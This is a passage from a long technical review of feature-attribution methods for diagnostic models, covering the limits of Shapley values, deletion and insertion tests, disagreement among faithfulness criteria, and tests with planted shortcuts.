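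The axiom about zero guarantees that a symptom with no effect gets a score of zero, but a symptom can also get zero because its large effects cancel out in the average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a prominent case in which researchers overlooked this and drew a conclusion that the axioms do not support. Liu and colleagues studied the eligibility criteria of cancer trials and concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival.

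The scores also don't show how the probability would change if a symptom changed. In the "A or B" model, A scores 0.3, but removing it changes nothing. In a model that simply adds 0.3 for A, A also scores 0.3 and appears in the same red on the heatmap, but removing it lowers the probability by 0.3.

### Why a score may not predict the effect of a change

Bilodeau and colleagues formalize this ambiguity in a theorem that covers every attribution method that is both complete and "linear". A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate term for each input, each input gets the score its term would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem does not apply to LIME, plain gradients or leave-one-out scores, because their scores need not add up as completeness requires.

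It also rests on two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values further away than the changes the user is asking about. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the patient's value with a simple bent line elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

Suppose two models use only body temperature. Both give a probability of 0.2 to the baseline patient, at 37 °C, and 0.6 to a patient at 39 °C. At 39 °C, the probability is still rising with temperature in the first model but falling in the second, where it peaked at 38.5 °C. Temperature scores 0.4 in both, because the scores must add up to the difference between the patient's probability and the baseline patient's. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the score whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the probability.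 Conversely, two models that give the same probabilities around 39 °C will give temperature different scores if their probabilities at 37 °C differ.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two behaviours and any score. As a result, if a user judges from the score alone whether the output would rise or fall, the sensitivity and specificity of that judgement cannot add up to more than 1, which a coin flip also achieves. Both figures are worst cases over all the models the user cannot rule out. Someone who knows nothing else about the model therefore has no guarantee of beating chance, though the scores for a particular hospital's model may still be informative. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, but the theorem covers only methods whose scores must add up.

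The problem extends beyond contrived worst cases. For a simple family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images, then tested whether the scores predicted the effect of modest changes to an input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables. None of the datasets was clinical, so the results are weak evidence of how often a symptom heatmap would fail.

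Linear models are an exception, because their scores do give the effect of a change. For very small changes, the gradient is reliable. Otherwise, the surest approach is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the inputs and output both range from 0 to 1 and the output never changes faster than the input. By the paper's formula, five random trials within 5% of the patient's value would detect a change of more than one percentage point over 90% of the time. Testing ten inputs jointly takes about 20,000 runs.

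The theorem applies only to inputs with more than a few possible values, such as a blood test or a pain rating from 0 to 10, so it does not cover yes/no symptoms. The two models in which A scores 0.3 show that the same ambiguity can still arise with these symptoms. But a yes/no symptom has only one other value, so running the model once more with that value resolves the ambiguity. A display could show this leave-one-out result next to the Shapley value with little extra computation.

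### When an irrelevant finding gets the higher score

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) opened a series of papers with the harsher claim that even exact Shapley values can rank a finding with no effect on the patient's output above one that determines it. Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two findings, here called fever and rash. The risk score is 1 for anyone with fever. Without fever, it is 1.5 with a rash and −0.5 without one. Each finding occurs independently in half the population, so the average score is 0.75. The patient has both findings.

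If fever comes first, it raises the score from 0.75 to 1. If it comes after rash, it lowers the score from 1.25 to 1. The two effects cancel, so fever gets zero. Rash adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after fever, so it gets the average, 0.25. The heatmap would colour the rash and leave the fever blank. But while this patient has a fever, the rash cannot change the score, whereas removing the fever would raise it to 1.5.

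*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree with four inputs that amounts to flagging a disease if exactly one of three symptoms is present and a fourth finding is absent. For a patient with none of the four, any one of the three symptoms would trigger the flag, and the fourth finding would make no difference. Yet the fourth finding has a Shapley value of 0.17, larger in size than the −0.12 of each symptom.

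They then checked all 65,534 possible yes/no rules for four inputs, leaving out the two that always give the same answer. In 62% of the rules, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one patient. The share of patients affected was much lower, about 10%, and an irrelevant input came first for fewer than 0.2%. Most of these rules look nothing like a trained diagnostic model, so these percentages don't estimate how often a real heatmap misleads. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that rules with this misranking exist for any number of inputs.

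Critics could object to the definitions, but *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that the results hold under a stricter notion of a minimal explanation and that the papers use the standard definition of Shapley values. Létoffé and colleagues answer the complaint that yes/no rules are artificial with models that have continuous output and the same flaw. They also quote a defence of SHAP that cites its record of discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations, and respond that popularity does not establish rigour.

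A better defence of the 0.25 score starts from Sarpong and Commey's point that asking which of two explanations is correct usually comes down to asking which axioms one prefers. The rash does matter for people without a fever, and the baseline includes them, so 0.25 is a correct answer to a question about the average comparison. This supports the arithmetic more than the heatmap, because a clinician looking at one patient is very unlikely to have that question in mind.

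The critics' own repair keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the value function, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes as the source of the problem. In the new function, a set of findings is worth 1 if holding them fixed guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. Fever then scores 1 and rash 0. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP, a program that estimates these scores, with SHAP on 11 datasets. They measured how much the top of the two rankings overlapped, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), and concluded that there was essentially no correlation. That conclusion is too strong, because the average overlap was zero for images of handwritten digits but 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers.

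For complex models, nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases. Because holding one more finding fixed cannot undo a guarantee, the new scores can never be negative, and a heatmap of them would have no blue.

### Symptoms that occur together

The fever and rash were independent, which real symptoms rarely are. Suppose two findings always occur together, each in half of patients, and the model uses only the first. Its output is 1 if the first finding is present and 0 if not. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) analyses a model of this kind. For a patient with both findings, the two versions start from these average outputs:

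| Findings known | Conditional | Marginal (interventional) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. The conditional version fills in the first finding from patients who have the second, all of whom also have the first, so the output is certain to be 1. The marginal version fills it in from the whole population, half of whom lack it, so the average output is 0.5. Averaged over both orders, the conditional values are 0.25 for each finding, and the marginal values are 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. If the second finding matched the first in only 90% of patients, the conditional values would be 0.3 and 0.2, and the marginal values would stay the same.

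The case for marginal values is clearest when somebody corrects the record. If a nurse deletes the second finding because it was a typing error, the output will not change, which agrees with the finding's score of 0. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar case for loan applicants, finding that marginal values were the better guide to what would change the decision.

The same paper favors conditional values for scientific discovery. It tested them on gene data with a sparse model, which tends to keep only one of several correlated inputs. Marginal values give a score of zero to the inputs that such a model dropped, and conditional values recovered more of the genes that mattered. However, marginal values recovered more of them when the model spread its weights across correlated genes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020)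 mentions that conditional values can also detect proxies. A lender's model may never use race but still rely on postcodes that stand in for it, and a conditional score for race can expose this.

Both conventions still have practical drawbacks. Conditional values require an estimate of how the symptoms relate, and a display that uses them needs a warning that a red symptom may have had no influence on the output. Marginal values require running the model on impossible patients, in this case patients with only one of the two findings. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots such artificial cases and finds that some fall well outside the data on which the model would have been trained.

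Retraining adds a problem that neither convention solves. An equally accurate new version of the model might use the second finding and ignore the first, and the marginal values would then be 0 and 0.5. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which includes a computer-checked proof, shows more generally that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally accurate models, and order every pair of inputs. A software update could therefore change the heatmap's colours without changing the diagnoses or their accuracy. Averaging the scores over many retrained models would make them more stable, but the heatmap would no longer describe the model in use.

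### Explanations with a guarantee

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of findings that guarantees the model's output. The model must give the same output for any other patient who matches this one on those findings, whatever the rest of the record contains. "Minimal" means that dropping any finding from the set would break the guarantee. For the patient with fever and rash, the only abductive explanation is the fever. If the "A or B" model makes its diagnosis at a probability of 0.5 or more, there are two abductive explanations, A alone and B alone, which one colour per symptom could not show.

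A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of findings whose change could alter the output. Shapley values do not identify such sets. The patient with none of the four findings has three of them, one for each symptom that could trigger the flag.

The guarantee covers every combination of inputs, including those no real patient could have, so an abductive explanation can list more inputs than it would need if it covered only possible patients. Computation is a bigger obstacle. Létoffé and colleagues report fast algorithms for several types of model, including algorithms for finding a single explanation, but for other types even one is hard to compute. A patient may also have many abductive explanations, and the designer then has to choose which to display.

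### An audit of three diagnostic datasets

Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, checked whether models rely on critical symptoms, combinations of findings that are enough for a clinician to make a diagnosis. For every patient with the critical combination, they first checked that the model gave a positive diagnosis. They then searched for an abductive explanation, a set of findings sufficient for the model's diagnosis, that did not include the combination. If one existed, they counted the case as misaligned.

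They tested up to three simple models per dataset: a single-layer neural network, logistic regression and a classifier trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They reduced all findings to yes/no values.

| Dataset | Records | Cases with the critical combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 569 | 180 | Best model (SGD) aligned in about 14% |
| Heart disease | 303 | 37 | Misaligned in under 6% (SGD) to about 14% (neural network) |
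| Mental health survey | 1,242 | 16 | Not pursued, too few cases |

No model missed a diagnosis in the breast or heart cases, so an accuracy test would have shown no difference between the two datasets. On the breast data, even the best-aligned model had some other sufficient reason in roughly 155 of the 180 cases. In the heart data, the percentages correspond to about two and five of the 37 patients.

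This is doubtful evidence about clinical reasoning, because no clinician supplied the critical symptoms. Sonna and Grastien inferred them from the data by looking for combinations that never occurred in a negative case. With 303 patients, a combination can easily meet that condition by chance. The breast cancer rule combines a low texture value with few concave points (dents in the outline of a cell nucleus), but few dents normally suggest a benign tumour. The audit also treats 357 tumours as positive, which is the number usually reported as benign in this dataset, so the labels may well be reversed. If they are, the audit tested whether the models use a sign of a benign tumour to diagnose cancer.

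The criterion is also strict. It counts a model as misaligned even if the model uses the critical symptoms, when a second good explanation for the diagnosis leaves them out. Sonna and Grastien propose a looser version that requires only one explanation to include the critical symptoms. The method seems worth keeping because, with rules from clinicians, it could establish whether a small model depends on the findings it should. The computation may be infeasible for the large networks behind many diagnostic tools.

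### Causes of the output and causes of the disease

Even a perfect explanation would describe only the model. In the mental health survey, the neural network predicted whether a person had sought treatment. Having medical coverage was the finding that most often mattered to its positive predictions, in 186 of 553 cases. Coverage is a sensible predictor because insurance makes treatment easier to afford. But a proof that coverage guaranteed the model's output would not be evidence that insurance causes mental illness, or even that insured people have more of it.

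Changing an input and rerunning the model shows what causes the model's output, not what causes the disease. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be read as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers rarely state these assumptions, and the assumptions hold even more rarely. To find out what causes a disease, researchers need trials, or observational studies designed to separate cause from association. The difference is especially clear with symptoms, which are mostly effects of the disease. If a painkiller stopped a patient's chest pain on exertion, the model's probability of angina would fall, but the heart's arteries would be as narrow as before.

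## Tests that remove symptoms and watch the diagnosis change

The most direct way to find out which symptoms a model relies on is to change the patient's record and run the model again. A deletion test removes the symptoms that a heatmap ranks highest and measures how far the probability of the suggested diagnosis falls. If the ranking is faithful, the probability should fall further than when the tester removes the same number of symptoms at random. An insertion test adds the highest-ranked symptoms to an empty record and measures how far the probability rises. A tester can also remove or add symptoms one at a time, plot the probability after each step and report the area under the curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

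Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two closely related measures that DeYoung and colleagues introduced for explanations of text:

comprehensiveness = f(patient) − f(patient without the top symptoms)

sufficiency = f(patient) − f(patient with only the top symptoms)

Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. Confusingly, a low sufficiency score means the top symptoms are enough to support the diagnosis. The same measures work for symptoms named in a language model's written reasons.

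The "A or B" model shows why a test needs a random control. For the patient with all three symptoms, Shapley values with a symptom-free baseline rank A and B above C, while leave-one-out scores rank C first and give A and B zero. Deleting the top two symptoms by Shapley value lowers the probability by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3. Deleting the top two by leave-one-out score removes C and either A or B, and lowers the probability by only 0.2. The three possible pairs give drops of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so deleting a random pair lowers it by 0.33 on average. Without this control, the drop of 0.2 would not show that the leave-one-out ranking does worse than chance.

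If the tester deletes only one symptom, the ranking of the two methods reverses. Removing C lowers the probability by 0.2, removing A or B doesn't change it, and removing a symptom at random lowers it by 0.07 on average. A developer who reports results for only one number of deletions can therefore make either method look better by choosing that number.

### Two tests on symptom data

Nushra and colleagues ran both tests on their naive Bayes model trained on Bangla symptom profiles. They used one of their ten data splits, which had 116 held-out profiles. The deletion columns below show the average drop in the probability of the predicted disease, and the insertion columns show the probability after adding symptoms to an empty profile.

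| Symptoms | Deletion, top-ranked | Deletion, random | Insertion, top-ranked | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.102 | 0.065 | 0.268 | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.335 | 0.201 | 0.701 | 0.634 |
| 3 | 0.592 | 0.431 | 0.882 | 0.862 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.784 | 0.989 | 0.961 |

The top-ranked symptoms have a larger effect than random ones in every row, but the difference is often small. Deleting the top symptom lowers the probability by only four percentage points more than deleting a random one. Most of the drop in the last row would have happened under any ranking, because deleting five symptoms leaves little of an average profile. The paper's figures for its synthetic profiles imply an average of only about five symptoms. The random insertions presumably also come from the patient's own symptoms, since five picked at random from the full list of 172 would be unlikely to raise the probability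 of the right disease to 96%.

Because naive Bayes scores are exact, these margins give some idea of what to expect from a faithful explanation on similar data. If a neural network's heatmap beats random deletion by only four points, that does not show the heatmap is poor. Nushra and colleagues claim only that the scores are faithful to the fitted model, not that the links between symptoms and diseases are clinically valid. The profiles are curated descriptions of diseases rather than patient records, and the paper gives no error margins for these averages.

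Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, used free text from Symptom2Disease, a dataset of 1,200 short first-person descriptions, 50 for each of 24 conditions. Ahmed adapted a language model with nine billion parameters to choose among the conditions, and it classified 95.4% of 240 test descriptions correctly. He then wrote four new narratives, split each into clauses and deleted one clause at a time.

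In the psoriasis narrative, deleting "dry silvery scales peeling off" lowered the probability of psoriasis from above 99.99% to 0.12%, and the model switched to impetigo, a bacterial skin infection. Deleting any other clause changed the probability by less than 0.001 percentage points. In the arthritis narrative, deleting the mention of painful joint swelling lowered the probability of arthritis from 98.7% to 8.2%. In the asthma and malaria narratives, no single deletion changed the probability of the diagnosis by more than 0.02 percentage points.

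These examples are illustrations rather than a test of the model. Ahmed chose the narratives and each disease's hallmark clauses himself, and no clinician reviewed them. There was also no random control, though one is hardly necessary when the drop is almost 100 points. The most useful result for a developer is probably the comparison with simpler models. Logistic regression on word counts reached 98.75% accuracy on the same test descriptions, and each word's contribution to its output can be calculated exactly. The large model was less accurate on this dataset and needed an extra method to explain its output.

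### Health records and medical text

Some larger tests use real medical data, though most are less directly about diagnosis. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compares explanation methods on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. The models predict one diagnosis, diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), as well as death and length of stay. The paper scores each method by comprehensiveness multiplied by one minus sufficiency, and recommends against black-box methods such as SHAP and LIME, which only query the model.

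The paper bases its recommendation partly on computing time. Explaining all 137,778 predictions of death would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. That would seriously hinder an audit of the whole dataset, but it is about eight seconds per patient for SHAP and under two for LIME, which a clinician could probably tolerate. The recommendation also doesn't help a hospital with a closed tool, because the hospital can't choose another method.

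The best method can change from one dataset to the next. *CID* (2025) proposes a new attribution method and tests it against three others on the Diabetes and Heart datasets. By comprehensiveness, the new method ranked first on Diabetes and tied with LIME for first on Heart. The comparison is fairly close to diagnosis, but the method's own developers ran it.

Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, tested explanations of a model that classifies published medical studies as methodologically rigorous or not. The model does not assess patients' symptoms. They deleted words in order of importance from 200 study descriptions and averaged the fall in the model's score. The average fall was 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients, with overlapping margins of error. They also had GPT-4o mask words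 and use the classifier's output to assign its own importance scores. These produced an average fall of at most 0.029, so a general-purpose language model is not a safe substitute for an attribution method, at least in this set-up.

### Patients unlike any in the training data

Deleting a symptom often produces a record that no patient would have, so a drop in probability may come from the strangeness of the record rather than the importance of the symptom. Ahmed's psoriasis case may be an example. After he deleted the scales, the narrative described only an itchy, cracked and bleeding red rash. The model gave impetigo a probability of 99.6%, but Ahmed notes that a clinician would probably have kept several possibilities open.

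Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, measured how much the removal method matters. He audited language models that return only a probability for each of a fixed set of options. Some of his texts were emergency vignettes that a program assembled from templates, and the model had to sort them into immediate, urgent and non-urgent. He either deleted the top-ranked words or replaced each with a placeholder, and averaged comprehensiveness over removals of 1% to 50% of the words.

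| Ranking | Words deleted | Words replaced by a placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.464 | 0.406 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.453 | 0.426 |
| Random | 0.056 | 0.111 |

LIME scores best when the test deletes words, and KernelSHAP scores best when it replaces them with placeholders. Placeholders also double the score for randomly chosen words, although those words are no more important than before. Delaunay attributes the difference to the placeholder, a symbol that was not in the model's original training. Every method still beats random removal by a wide margin, so the evidence that the rankings contain real information is stronger than the evidence for which method is best. The figures come from the smallest model in the audit, which sorted only 64% of the vignettes correctly, and the task was to judge urgency rather than make a diagnosis.

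The random control partly corrects for this problem, since random deletions also create strange records. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy: delete the top-ranked features from the training data too, retrain the model and measure the loss of accuracy. The shortened records then resemble those the model was trained on. However, the retrained model is not the one used in the clinic, and it may have learned to rely on a redundant symptom that the original did not use.

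A developer could also fill the gap with values from similar patients, as conditional Shapley values do. A simpler option is to train the model on incomplete records. To improve accuracy, Nushra and colleagues added synthetic profiles in which each symptom had a 10% chance of being deleted, so their model had at least been trained on records with a symptom or two missing.

### Absent, or never asked about

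Knowing that a patient has no fever is more informative than not knowing whether they have one. Many deletion tests don't distinguish between an absent symptom and an unrecorded one, and this can change which symptom looks most important.

Changing a symptom to "unknown" can produce a different importance ranking from changing it to "absent". Suppose a naive Bayes model is diagnosing a patient who has both breathlessness and leg swelling. Breathlessness occurs in 90% of patients with the top-ranked disease and 30% of those with the runner-up. Leg swelling occurs in 50% and 10%. Breathlessness therefore adds 1.10 to the log-odds of the top-ranked disease over the runner-up, and leg swelling adds 1.61. Changing a symptom to "unknown" removes only this contribution, so leg swelling ranks higher. Changing it to "absent" also adds the evidence against the disease, which is −1.95 for breathlessness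 and −0.59 for leg swelling. The log-odds then fall by 3.04 for breathlessness and 2.20 for leg swelling, so breathlessness ranks higher.

The Bangla test has this mismatch. The dataset records symptoms only as present or absent, so deleting a symptom marks it as absent, but the scores used for the ranking measure only what a symptom adds by being present. This may partly explain the small margins over random deletion. Accuracy also fell from 97% to 41% when Nushra and colleagues kept only 30% of the symptoms in each profile. Some of that fall was unavoidable because the model had less evidence, but some probably came from the same coding, which treats every missing symptom as absent.

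If the model accepts "unknown" as an answer, as Infermedica's engine does, the developer can run the test with the symptom marked unknown and again with it marked absent, and report both results. In free text, deleting a clause only leaves the symptom unmentioned. To test how the model treats its absence, the tester has to write in a denial, for example by replacing the silvery scales with "no scaling".

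### Redundant symptoms

Ahmed's asthma narrative includes constant coughing, thick sputum, breathlessness and exhaustion. Deleting any one of them changed the probability by less than 0.001 points, so a leave-one-out heatmap would give breathlessness the same near-zero score as exhaustion. Ahmed regards stability as desirable when the deleted symptom is secondary. But as with A and B, a score near zero may only mean that the other symptoms are enough for the diagnosis. If the colours are scaled to the patient's largest score, the malaria heatmap would show severe chills in deep red, even though deleting them lowered the probability by only 0.02 percentage points.

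Measuring the change in log-odds rather than probability helps when the probability is already close to 100%. In the malaria narrative, deleting the chills lowered the probability only from 99.98% to 99.96%, but this roughly doubled the combined probability of all other diagnoses. Delaunay gives a similar example with two danger signs in an emergency patient. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a substantial loss of evidence, while the probability falls only from 98.9% to 94.3%.

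Log-odds cannot help when removing a symptom does not change the output at all, as with the "A or B" rule. The tester then has to remove symptoms in groups. Tests with planted causes confirm that removing symptoms one at a time can miss interchangeable triggers. Trying every combination takes 15 runs with four clauses, as in Ahmed's narratives, but with 20 symptoms there are 1,140 groups of three alone. A practical compromise would be to ask clinicians which questionnaire items describe the same complaint and remove those together.

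### Different methods on the same case

Zhou and colleagues' two best methods did almost equally well in the deletion test, but their scores for individual words had a correlation of only 0.37. This fits the low agreement that Krishna and colleagues found. Two heatmaps can therefore pass the same test and still highlight largely different things. Apart from differences in baseline, this is probably because a deletion test mainly checks whether the top-ranked words include influential ones, and a long text may have several sets of influential words.

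In one of Delaunay's vignettes, a 23-year-old woman has been having a seizure for more than five minutes, with very low blood pressure and cold, clammy skin, and a relative insists that she be seen first. Leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP all rank "seizing" first. Leave-one-out ranks part of the blood pressure reading second, while the other two rank "emergency" second, from the phrase "emergency department". LIME gives "insists" a score of −0.01 and KernelSHAP gives it +0.05, so the word would be faintly blue on one heatmap and faintly red on the other. A doctor could learn the main point from any of the three heatmaps, but could not safely rely much on the paler colours.

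### Repeated runs and small changes

Methods that sample combinations of symptoms can give different scores each time they run. On ten texts, Delaunay compared rankings from smaller samples with a ranking from 1,024 combinations. For the multiple-choice questions, KernelSHAP's rank correlation with the larger sample was 0.67 with 128 combinations and 0.84 with 512. LIME was somewhat less stable, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.79. KernelSHAP's rankings from 512 and 1,024 combinations shared 84% of their top fifth of words.

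Symptom lists are often short enough to avoid this. With a symptom-free baseline, the software can run all 512 combinations for a patient with nine positive findings. For longer lists, the developer can run the explanation several times and leave a symptom uncoloured if its score changes sign between runs.

Instability is more worrying when the heatmap changes but the patient's answers barely do. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a clinical system that turns SHAP values into written explanations, measures this by adding noise to the inputs and comparing the lists of top-ranked features before and after. The score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number of distinct features across the two. If the top three change from fever, cough and rash to fever, cough and headache, the score is two out of four, or 0.5.

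Published results of this kind for symptom heatmaps seem to be scarce, but there is better evidence on the predictions themselves. When Delaunay introduced typing errors into a fifth of the longer words in general, non-medical texts, the smallest model changed its answer in 17% of cases and three larger ones in 5% to 8%. When the suggested diagnosis changes, the heatmap will usually change too, even if the attribution method is stable. The heatmap may also change when the diagnosis does not. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that deliberate manipulation can produce almost any attribution map while hardly affecting the prediction.

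Stability is worth having, but it does not establish faithfulness. A display that marked fever red for every patient would be perfectly stable.

### When the tests themselves disagree

In the "A or B" example, the leave-one-out ranking did better when the test deleted one symptom, but the Shapley values do better on sufficiency. Keeping only A leaves a probability of 0.7 and a sufficiency score of 0.2, while keeping only C leaves 0.3 and a score of 0.6. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three accepted criteria: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change predicted from the scores and the actual change when the tester alters the input.

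Their proof uses a single patient with four findings. Rescaled to probabilities, the model gives this patient 100%, and deleting findings 1 to 4 one at a time lowers that by 60, 15, 10 and 5 points. Three explanations each highlight a different pair:

| Highlighted findings | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
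| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation scores best on one of the three measures. The explanation that highlights findings 1 and 2 perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any one finding, but it scores worst on the other two measures. The model is not especially odd, since adding a finding never lowers its output.

The proof shows that reversals are possible, not that they are common. In Delaunay's vignettes, LIME had the best comprehensiveness with deleted words and KernelSHAP had the best sufficiency, but the gaps between them were 0.01 and 0.04, and both were far ahead of random. Disagreement of that size matters to a researcher trying to identify the best method, but much less to a hospital that wants to know whether the colours mean anything.

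Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims. Their argument concerns the notices that American lenders must send to people they turn down, but it also applies to symptoms. If a heatmap's legend describes the red symptoms as the ones the diagnosis depends on, the relevant test is comprehensiveness. If it describes them as enough to support the diagnosis, the relevant test is sufficiency. If the display shows a number beside each symptom and presents it as the effect of removing that symptom, the developer should report infidelity. The developer needs to settle the wording, the criterion and the method of removal before running the test, because anyone who chooses them afterwards can usually find a combination that favours their preferred heatmap.

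## Tests in which the true cause is known

The formula of the "A or B" model shows that a heatmap with A and B left blank has missed two symptoms, so there is no need to choose between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Most diagnostic models have no formula that a person could read this way. Researchers therefore build or alter a model so that they know what determines its output, and then check whether the heatmap highlights it.

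### Synthetic patients

The surest way to know what a model does is to write it by hand. *VARSHAP* (2025) uses a simplified, invented population of patients in three groups to compare attribution methods on neural networks trained on the patients' data and on code that directly applies the rules behind that data. Wrong scores for the coded rules must come from the attribution method or its baseline, because no training was involved. If the scores look wrong only for the network, it may have learned something other than those rules.

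A benchmark that uses only trained networks can't distinguish these two cases. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates datasets of 5,000 records with 20 inputs each, only five or six of which carry information about the three possible classes. It calculates each input's true importance from the generating rule and scores the attribution methods only on test records that the network classified correctly, roughly 840 to 920 out of 1,000. This restriction helps, but a network can reach the right class partly by relying on uninformative inputs, and a method that correctly showed this would receive a lower score. In the simplest dataset, the true scores are also absolute values, so they don't test whether a method gets the direction of an effect right.

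*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead derives each input's true importance from how the trained model behaves when the tester changes its inputs. It criticises some earlier benchmarks for giving each input one importance for the whole dataset, which can't be used to test the explanation of a single patient's diagnosis. But this "true" importance depends on how the tester changes the inputs, so an attribution method that makes similar changes probably has an advantage.

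Tests on synthetic data have also led to a dispute about what the true answer is. A suppressor variable has no statistical link to the disease but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. Suppose a breathlessness rating is one point for heart failure plus one point for being unfit. Half the population has heart failure and half is unfit, and unfit people have heart failure as often as fit people. A model can then predict heart failure perfectly by subtracting unfitness, the suppressor, from the rating. For an unfit patient with heart failure, measured against the average patient, the rating gets an importance score of +1 and unfitness gets −0.5.

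*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines importance as a statistical dependence between the input and the disease, so that −0.5 would count as a mistake. It reports that many popular methods perform poorly by this standard, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the same criticism. The −0.5 is still faithful to the model, which does subtract unfitness. The criticism is more useful as a warning that readers may conclude from the blue that unfit people are less likely to have heart failure, which is true only among people with the same breathlessness rating. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) acknowledges that its analysis covers only a linear case and a definition of importance based on one variable at a time.

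### Planted shortcuts the tester knows about

Testers can plant a shortcut in a realistic model so that they know one cause of its output. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with text classifiers, so their study is the closest match to a model that reads a patient's own description. They inserted invented words into film reviews and online comments and made those words determine the label. In the easiest version, a single word was enough. In the harder versions, the word counted only if a second word was also present, or the order of two words determined the label.

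They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. Models trained on the altered data classified at least 99.7% of the shortcut examples correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. After this check, they tested whether the invented words ranked highest in each heatmap. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT, one of the two types of model. Details such as the choice of baseline could change the result considerably. A developer therefore has to test a method on the model in question, with the settings the display will use, rather than choose it by reputation.

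The developer of a symptom checker could copy the procedure with fairly little effort. They would add a meaningless phrase, such as "seen on the blue ward", to some training records and label all of those records as gout. After training, they would add the phrase to records of other diseases, confirm that the diagnosis switches to gout, and check whether the heatmaps highlight the phrase.

### Shortcuts the tester doesn't know about

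In practice, a hospital isn't told which spurious signal to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For one set of models, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as relying on the tag only if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty class. In a clean comparison model, the figure had to be below 10%.

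They measured how similar the heatmaps were on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. For the hand X-rays, the results were:

| Method | Tagged X-ray, model that uses the tag: similarity to a map of the tag alone | Untagged X-ray: similarity between the two models' maps | Tagged X-ray, clean model: similarity to a map of the tag alone |
|---|---|---|---|
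| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The first column of figures is for a tester who suspects the tag and looks at X-rays that have one. All four methods highlight it reasonably well, but the last column shows that they also highlight it to some extent when the model ignores it. Guided backpropagation, a modified form of the gradient, finds the tag best but also highlights it most strongly when the model ignores it. Every method did poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag.

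The middle column is for a tester who doesn't suspect a shortcut and looks only at ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut in this case. Their figures clearly support this for guided backpropagation, but the other three methods score below 0.4, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale. The maps from the two models do differ, but the difference is of little use because the tag isn't in the picture to be highlighted and a hospital doesn't have a shortcut-free version of its model for comparison. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

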